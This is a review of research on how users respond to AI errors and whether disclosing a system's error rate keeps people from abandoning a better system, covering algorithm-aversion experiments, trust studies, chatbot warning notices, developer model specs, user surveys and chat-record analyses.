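People may stop using an AI system altogether once they learn which of its answers were wrong. This protects them if the system is bad, but leaves them worse off if it is still better than whatever they use instead. Telling users the error rate in advance might keep them from abandoning a better system by making its first error less surprising.

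### Choosing a person over a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it forecasts better than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) ran five studies to test whether seeing an algorithm's errors causes this reluctance. In three, participants read business-school applications and predicted how well each student had done compared with classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

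In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts beside the true outcomes, a human's forecasts beside the true outcomes, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

According to Daniel Kluver's review of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, about 60–70% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 20–40% of those who had. Seeing the human forecasts did not significantly change people's choices, although the human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the business-school task and nearly twice as large on the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies, even the people who saw the model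 do better chose it significantly less often than those who had not seen it perform.

The larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, only partly supports the explanation that people had expected the model to be almost perfect. People who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six exactly right. They expected its average error to be 5.1 ranks, close to the true figure of about 4.3. Telling them the average error would therefore have added little, but telling them how rarely the model was exactly right might have prepared them for what they were about to see. A chatbot's error rate is more like the number of exactly right rankings than the average error, because it counts wrong answers.

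People's confidence in themselves also affected whether they chose the model. In one study, the researchers paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier standard than the others had to meet. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model. This fits the evidence from the loan and fact-checking experiments that people underuse accurate systems because they overestimate themselves.

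### When the aversion appears

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (MIT, 2022) summarises two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster on a statistical prediction task. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as its errors became smaller or the human's became larger. People turned against the AI when its error was larger than the one they expected from a human, not merely when it did worse than they had expected.

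If the same is true of chatbots, lowering people's expectations of the AI will not be enough to keep them using it. Somebody who reads "wrong 20% of the time" but expects to be wrong only 10% of the time without the AI has a reason to stop using it. Yu's results on reference points suggest that the developer would also have to say how often people get the same questions wrong.

This does not fully explain the airline study. Participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3, yet they were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, later research by Dietvorst and Bharti suggests that people will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one. Such people could believe a disclosed average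 error and still abandon the model. This motive should matter less for factual questions, where a correct answer is the best possible result.

Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, report three studies in which people responded more favourably to a failure when the researchers called the system "AI" rather than "algorithmic". Their explanation comes from attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events. People expect a failure to happen again if they think its cause is stable, and they tend to see an algorithm as following fixed rules and an AI as able to learn.

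Companies usually call chatbots AI, so aversion to them may be weaker than aversion to the "statistical model" in the forecasting studies. Giving an error rate could undo some of that advantage. "Wrong 20% of the time" implies a stable cause that will keep producing errors at a steady rate, while "it can make mistakes" lets users treat a failure as a one-off. If so, the number would keep fewer users than the words. However, staying is not a better decision if the user wrongly expects the system to learn from its mistake.

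### Severe errors and late errors

An error's severity and timing affect how much it damages trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people act as military operators or social media moderators. Each saw 14 images that an AI had classified. Most saw the AI flag one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. This mistake was either mild or severe. The rest saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

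The timing of the error made little difference to average trust, which was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. When the error came last, trust averaged 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. People who saw the error first had 13 correct classifications to reassure them before they rated their trust. One social media moderator wrote that their opinion had gone from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool".

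Freel and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that late, severe errors damage trust most when the stakes are high. They base it on the differences between groups being significant only in the military scenario. A severe error at the end left trust 0.85 points lower than no error in that scenario and 0.55 points lower in the social media one. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish that these drops differed. When the researchers left out the people who had seen no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (*p* = .08).

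An error rate doesn't measure how serious the errors are. One participant complained that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one", so they already knew that it was usually right. The type of error may also matter. Freel and colleagues studied only false alarms, but they cite early work on setting users' expectations of AI by Kocielnik and colleagues (2019). That work found that people respond differently to false alarms and missed detections, and that they judge a false alarm partly by how serious the consequences of ignoring the warning would be.

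### What people will pay for a tool they have seen fail

The preregistered experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* comes closer to measuring use than Freel and colleagues' study, whose participants rated their trust but never had to decide whether to keep using the AI. 577 Americans watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from text prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors.

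Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. The computer drew a random price for each diagram. Anybody who had bid at least that much paid the price, wrote a prompt, and earned $0.50 if the tool succeeded. Under these rules, people who do not mind risk do best by bidding exactly what they think the attempt is worth, which is $0.45 if they think the tool has a 90% chance of succeeding.

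| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of an attempt at the same error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The value of an attempt fell by 20 cents across the three groups, but the average bid fell by only six cents. People undervalued the most reliable tool by the widest margin. The last column is approximate, because participants wrote their own prompts and may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. Risk aversion would also have lowered bids. But neither reason fully explains why the bids differed so little. Even people who had seen the errors and read the percentage did not adjust their bids much, so a figure that users read once before they start may also have little effect.

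The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids, $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, did not differ significantly. In an exploratory analysis, when the tool had failed on half of the diagrams, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less if the failures were on easy ones. These people might benefit most from an explanation that AI can fail at things people find easy. The researchers suggest that a follow-up experiment could tell some participants about the tool's pattern of errors.

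Participants did not see what the tool made from their prompts until the end, so the experiment measured their willingness to start using a tool with known faults. It could not show whether they would have stopped using it after it failed.

### Praise before an error and explanations after it

Companies often describe an AI as competent before people use it, which is roughly the opposite of disclosing its errors. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports an experiment by Smith, Amo and Gonzalez at the University at Buffalo. They gave more than 300 working adults workplace scenarios involving an AI described either as highly competent or in neutral terms. Participants then learned that the AI had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. Describing the AI as highly competent increased trust and made people more forgiving of minor errors, but it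 did not help after major ones.

This result fits poorly with the idea that disclosure protects trust by lowering expectations, since raising expectations seems to have protected trust when the errors were small. But the researchers did not warn any group about errors, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would have protected trust better or worse than praise. The AI and its errors were also imaginary. Gonzalez recommends explaining to employees why occasional mistakes happen so that trust doesn't collapse, but the experiment did not test this.

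Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested explanations given after an error. In the first experiment, the 189 participants initially preferred an algorithmic financial adviser to a human one. In the second, 294 people dealt with an adviser over three rounds. A single piece of inaccurate advice reduced trust substantially, and accuracy accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust. Explanations after the error helped trust recover, and there was some evidence that it rose above its original level.

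People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. Han and Ko present the recovery as evidence that good explanations can repair trust. But higher trust after a mistake is not necessarily an improvement, because explaining an error does not make the next advice more accurate. An explanation can at least address the particular mistake a user has seen, which an advance notice cannot.

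### Telling people the average error first

A second set of forecasting experiments comes closest to testing whether disclosure prevents abandonment. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) told all participants the model's average error in advance. It was 17.5 percentiles for predicting students' scores on a standardised maths test and 4.3 ranks for the airline task. In the first three experiments, participants then chose between the model's forecasts and their own without seeing either perform. If they chose the model, some could not change its forecasts, while others could change them within limits.

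| Task | Participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 73–76% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75–77% |
| Test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 68–71% |

When people knew the model's average error but could not change its forecasts, most chose their own forecasts, although the model was more accurate. Kluver estimates that in the 2015 studies, about 60–70% of people who had no error figure and had not seen the model perform chose the model. The error figure may therefore have put some people off. If so, disclosure made them abandon the model before its first failure instead of after it. The comparison is loose because the two papers also differed in payments and number of forecasts.

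Letting people change the forecasts made a much larger difference, and the size of the change allowed hardly mattered. In the third experiment, 71% of people chose the model when they could move its forecasts by ten percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by only two. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists this kind of control among the remedies researchers have tried, along with letting people choose the training algorithm and making models more transparent.

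The fourth experiment, with 818 people, followed the sequence needed to test abandonment. Participants first learned the model's average error and then used it for ten forecasts. Some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them by up to ten percentiles or as much as they liked. After learning how far off their forecasts had been, they chose a method for ten more.

In the second round, 12% of those who had been unable to adjust the model chose to rely on it completely, compared with 30% of those who had been able to. But the most common choice in every group was to use the model and adjust it. The published test statistics imply that only about one person in six went back to forecasting without it. Their second-round forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with about 18 for people who used the model unchanged or adjusted it within the ten-percentile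 limit.

Most people who knew about the model's errors beforehand and then saw their effects therefore kept using it in some form. Everyone received the disclosure, so its contribution can't be determined. People may have kept using the model because they could adjust its forecasts. Chatbot users can always make similar adjustments, by editing a draft or ignoring part of an answer, which may make them less likely to abandon a chatbot completely.

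None of these experiments both used a language model and compared how a stated error rate, a verbal warning and no disclosure affect continued use after a failure. Results from experiments that measured other outcomes are suggestive but mixed. In the speed-dating experiments, the effect of stated accuracy sometimes persisted after feedback, but the effect of Warren and colleagues' confidence displays did not. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, urging people to be sceptical limited the rise in distrust but did not visibly change their behaviour.

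### Early and late admission

Research on AI authorship offers an analogy for the timing of disclosure. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some posts had a label saying that AI had generated or edited them, some had a label saying that AI was not involved, and others did not mention AI. One group saw unlabelled posts and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it. The posts were real CDC material and, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI.

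People who learned about the AI afterwards rated the CDC half a point lower for trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen a label from the start. They also rated it less transparent. The theory of stealing thunder predicts this advantage for early disclosure. However, early disclosure did not make the CDC seem significantly more transparent than saying nothing.

Early disclosure also lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Long and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it harmed the CDC too. Their analysis shows small falls in the agency's trustworthiness and expertise after disclosure, but their discussion attributes no such harm to early disclosure. They also state that people who saw a label knew 17% less of the content, but this figure appears to be a reduction in the odds of answering a question correctly. With about 79% of answers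 correct overall, it corresponds to a fall of roughly three percentage points.

The analogy with error rates is limited. An error rate measures faults, but a message is not faulty just because an AI produced it. The late admission also revealed deliberate concealment, while a user who catches a chatbot in a mistake usually learns nothing about what its developer knew. The result is more relevant to a developer who measures a high error rate and keeps it secret until the press exposes it. Even then, the experiment measured opinions of the source, not whether people stopped using it. The disclosures made no significant difference to how often people clicked a link for more information.

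### When leaving is the right decision

Continued use is a sign of success only if the system is better than the alternative. A user who is right 60% of the time without help loses 20 correct answers in every hundred by abandoning a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, but gains 20 by abandoning one that is right 40% of the time. A disclosure that keeps more people using both chatbots helps users of the better one and harms users of the worse one. In the forecasting studies, the model was better than the alternative. In the first of the 2015 studies, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model's forecasts and $1.38 by choosing their own.

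In principle, an error rate can help users tell the two situations apart. Suppose a user knows nothing about a chatbot and considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely. If its first answer is wrong, its expected accuracy under Bayes' rule is 33%, so going back to working alone is reasonable. If the user had known that the chatbot got 80 of 100 similar questions right, one wrong answer would lower its expected accuracy only from 79.4% to 78.6%. Few users start out knowing so little, but the calculation shows how a credible figure could justify more patience with a good system.

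The same figure can also justify abandoning the system. A chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time has a 32% chance of getting at least three of its first ten answers wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is about 1%. A user who has read "wrong 5% of the time" and then finds three errors in ten answers therefore has good reason to doubt that the figure applies to their questions. The warning "It can make mistakes" is compatible with any number of errors, so users can't test it this way. If the warning makes people more tolerant of failure, it may do so for bad systems as well as good ones. The small differences between bids in the diagram experiment suggest that many people would not make full use of the figure either.

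These calculations treat all errors as equally serious. One of Freel and colleagues' participants refused to trust the classifier because its single mistake "could have ended lives". A system that makes one catastrophic error in a hundred decisions can be a worse choice than a person who makes ten trivial errors, so a user who abandons the system after that error may be right to do so, even if they knew the error rate beforehand.

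## Surveys, interviews and records from chatbots in use

Surveys and chat records show how people behave when they use ordinary chatbots, often to ask questions that matter to them. The developer decides what these users read about the AI's errors, and they see it every day. Unlike in the experiments, nobody assigned the notices at random, so it is harder to tell what caused the behaviour.

### What users see

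The usual disclosure is a short notice that gives no error rate. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the notice below ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Please check important information". In 2023, the notice had said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information". The programmer Simon Willison called this a massive understatement after ChatGPT assured a user that an invented court case was in legal databases, which ChatGPT could not search. He thought one sentence in a footer could not "inoculate" people against such behaviour, and proposed showing tips within the conversation instead.

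Chatbots show the notice in different places. In TechMagic's *AI patterns library*, a collection of interface designs, Microsoft Copilot's notice is below the text box and Claude's is below each message, near the copy buttons. TechMagic expects people to see Claude's notice because they look there when they copy an answer, which is plausible but needs testing. The travel site Booking puts its notice at the top of the chat, where it scrolls away after one or two replies.

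Companies can be much blunter in their terms of use. In its Copilot terms, updated in October 2025, Microsoft described the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people to use it at their own risk, as TechSpot reported. Microsoft later called this "legacy language" and promised to change it, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026).

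One of Microsoft's design guidelines is to make clear how well a system can do what it does. Microsoft gives a Copilot message that includes the words "I do make mistakes" as an example of good practice. The message gives no error rate, so it fits the guideline only on a generous reading. In a similar example, Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, the company adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and that developers should test them on users.

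Developers publish some error rates, but in technical documents that few users are likely to come across. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, for example, gave hallucination rates of 33% and 48% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI uses to provoke hallucinations. Users who do see these rates could easily be misled, because rates on deliberately difficult questions are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

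Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act require the provider of a high-risk system to state its accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Those instructions are for the organisation that deploys the system, such as a bank or an employer, and not for the public. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. A general chatbot usually falls into neither group. Its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but does not have to tell them how often it makes mistakes.

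### What developers want models to say about their uncertainty

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version made expressing uncertainty a guideline. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and context can override them even if nobody explicitly asks.

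In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also wanted answers about sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and finance to include a short disclaimer saying that the model is not a professional or advising the user to see one. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The good answer gives the typical cause, a drop in blood pressure, but mentions that there are others and says when to see a doctor, while the bad answer tells the user that they have the condition. OpenAI treats these disclaimers as separate from ChatGPT's general notice, which appears whatever the model writes.

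OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. The version of 18 August 2026 added a section on the model's capabilities and limits, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, covers being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly aims for the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

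A model could meet these standards in every answer without giving its overall error rate. Users would still need a general warning that the model makes some mistakes confidently.

### Caution after hallucinations

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Most of the questions were open-ended. Five people had never used a language model. Of the other 187, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% had noticed one. While 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

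Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations make people selectively cautious rather than generally mistrustful. Many of the comments support this. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. But the 49% probably makes trust look more robust than it is, because it appears to be a share of all 187 users, including those who had never noticed a hallucination and so had no reason to change their minds.

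The survey itself caused some of the loss of trust, because the researchers showed everyone an example of a hallucination. One participant who had apparently not known about the problem wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. These reactions resemble the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose cards lowered trust most among people who knew least about language models.

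When the researchers asked how to deal with hallucinations, 16% of participants recommended clear warnings, and one wanted "a prominent indication that hallucinations may occur". ChatGPT already had a notice, which these participants had either overlooked or thought was not prominent enough. Others asked for a confidence score with each answer, much as the students in the classroom tutor experiment had.

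### How many people check

In the same survey, 38% said they always checked answers, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never checked. Ryser and colleagues also cite two much larger surveys that seem to show less checking. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In the other, by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content, and in Germany only 27% did.

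The figures may be closer than they look, because people who check only important answers still rely on others without checking. Together, these selective checkers and those who never check make up 62% of Ryser and colleagues' participants, close to KPMG's 66%.

The 38% of Ryser and colleagues' participants who said they always check are harder to believe, because only 14 of the 1,000 Americans in Warren and colleagues' survey said the same. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so their participants may have been unusually careful. But some who said they verified everything admitted elsewhere that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically. People may not count reading a summary as relying on an answer.

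Few participants described giving up on language models. Two said they had cut back on using them as a supporting tool, and another had gone back to Google for information. One became suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. These comments do not give a rate of abandonment, but they suggest that people often respond to errors by changing what they use a chatbot for. A survey that asks only whether people still use a chatbot would miss this change.

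### A warning shown only at login

Hannig, Bush and colleagues studied a German university that offered its own chatbot, which by default ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same model ChatGPT used at the time. The university's chatbot warned about hallucinations on the login page but not during the chat, while ChatGPT's notice stayed on screen. In *Campus AI vs Commercial AI* (2025), a design paper written before data collection, the researchers predicted that a less visible warning would make people less cautious and lead them to notice fewer errors.

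In spring 2025, 116 students and employees who used both systems at least once a month rated each one from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious behaviour | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |

People reported being equally cautious with both systems (*p* = .19), but they noticed fewer hallucinations in the university's chatbot (*d* = −0.72) and trusted it more (*d* = 0.73). Among people who used only one of the systems, there was also a difference in noticed hallucinations, but not in trust.

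Users of the university's chatbot may have noticed fewer errors because it made fewer, so the researchers asked both systems 50 questions that often attract false answers. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. Hannig and colleagues suggest that users of the university's version may have become less attentive and underestimated the risk. A gap of six answers in 50 could easily arise by chance, so the test is poor evidence that the university's chatbot was less accurate than ChatGPT, but it is reasonable evidence that it was not much more accurate.

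It is also far from clear that the warning caused the difference. The university's chatbot carried its logo and colours, which could make people less critical of it. People used it almost entirely for work or study, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. They also used ChatGPT more often, which gave them more chances to see it fail. The effect of which chatbot people used did not depend significantly on how often they used it, but that analysis cannot rule out every difference in use. About 41% had also switched the university's chatbot to another model at some point, although the results were the same among those who never had.

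The finding on caution has different weaknesses. The three questions about it did not consistently measure the same thing, and the average scores were already above 4 out of 5, which left little room for a difference. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and people who believe they check important answers will probably say so about any chatbot.

### When users question an answer

Chat records avoid the problem of self-reporting. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's reply to each. One collection held chats that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other held ChatGPT conversations that people had agreed to contribute. A language model classified each reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, challenging if the user objected or made a correction,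 and accepting if the user carried on without doing either.

In 368,644 cases, a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users checked or challenged it in 28.7% of these cases and accepted it in the rest. The true rate is uncertain. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking or challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

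Uncertain wording made only a small difference. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were 1.10 times as likely to check it, relative to accepting it, and 1.04 times as likely to challenge it. If 10 users normally checked the answer by asking for support for every 100 who accepted it, 11 would do so when it expressed uncertainty. Both ratios were a little over 1.2 when a chatbot suggested verifying something. Disclaimers within the answer were also associated with more checking and challenging.

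The wording may not have caused even these small ratios. Models tend to hedge on difficult questions, which they more often get wrong, so users may have been reacting to a doubtful answer rather than to the hedge. The records also can't be used to measure the effect of permanent notices like ChatGPT's, because every ChatGPT user sees the same notice, leaving no group without it to compare.

In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five exchanges of this kind, users questioned more than 70% of answers. Conversations about technical help were much more likely to be in that group than conversations about writing (14.0% against 5.2%). People who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one than people who had accepted it. This was mostly because users were more sceptical throughout some conversations than others, and doubting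 one answer evidently does little to make a user doubt the next. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the difference nearly vanished, although it was about four points in conversations with ten or more exchanges.

The answers also gave users few sources to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, so the share with links was probably higher in the answers users saw. Users who follow a notice to check important information have more work to do when an answer mentions "studies" without identifying any.

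### Comparing real use with the experiments

The chat records broadly agree with the experiments on wording. Spearing and colleagues found no detectable effect of ChatGPT's notice, and Warren and colleagues found small differences between their confidence displays. Kim and colleagues found a larger effect, in that first-person hedges prompted more people to search the internet. This does not contradict the chat records, which cannot capture a search in another window. In those records, a user who looks up an answer, confirms it and carries on counts as accepting it.

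The idea that people think harder when the stakes are high has more support from the field evidence than from the experiments. The topic made little difference in Warren and colleagues' experiment, but their participants had nothing at stake. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they decided whether to check an answer by considering what would happen if it were wrong. That is only what they say they do, and users may be sceptical in conversations about technical problems simply because they find out quickly when a suggested fix does not work.

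Neither the surveys nor the chat records measure overreliance directly. Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right, so the 71.3% that users accepted may have been mostly correct. The university study shows that perceived errors can differ between two systems with the same underlying model, but it did not test whether users could tell right answers from wrong ones, and the experiments remain better evidence on that question.

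The findings differ most on abandonment. In Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting studies, most people who had watched the model perform declined to use it, whereas most of Ryser and colleagues' participants still used language models after noticing hallucinations. This may be partly because the forecasters had to choose between the model and a human, while chatbot users can keep using a chatbot for brainstorming and stop asking it for facts. That explanation fits the later finding that people were much more willing to use a model whose forecasts they could adjust.

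Another reason is that people who leave are often missing from the data. The university study compared people who still used both systems, and Biswas and Lin excluded any answer that received no reply, so a user who saw a mistake and left for good without replying would not be counted. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot, 300 lose most of their trust after an error, and 200 of those stop using it. A survey of the remaining 800 would show that 100 of them, or 12.5%, had lost most of their trust, when the true figure for everyone who tried it is 30%.

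The same gap can make a successful disclosure look harmful. If a notice about errors persuaded half of the 200 leavers to stay, a survey would show that 200 of 900 users, or 22%, had lost trust. Anyone comparing the two surveys would conclude that the notice had damaged trust, although it had only kept 100 doubtful users from leaving. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to follow everyone who started using the chatbot, including those who left. Developers could do this with their usage records, and could also randomly assign different notices to new users.
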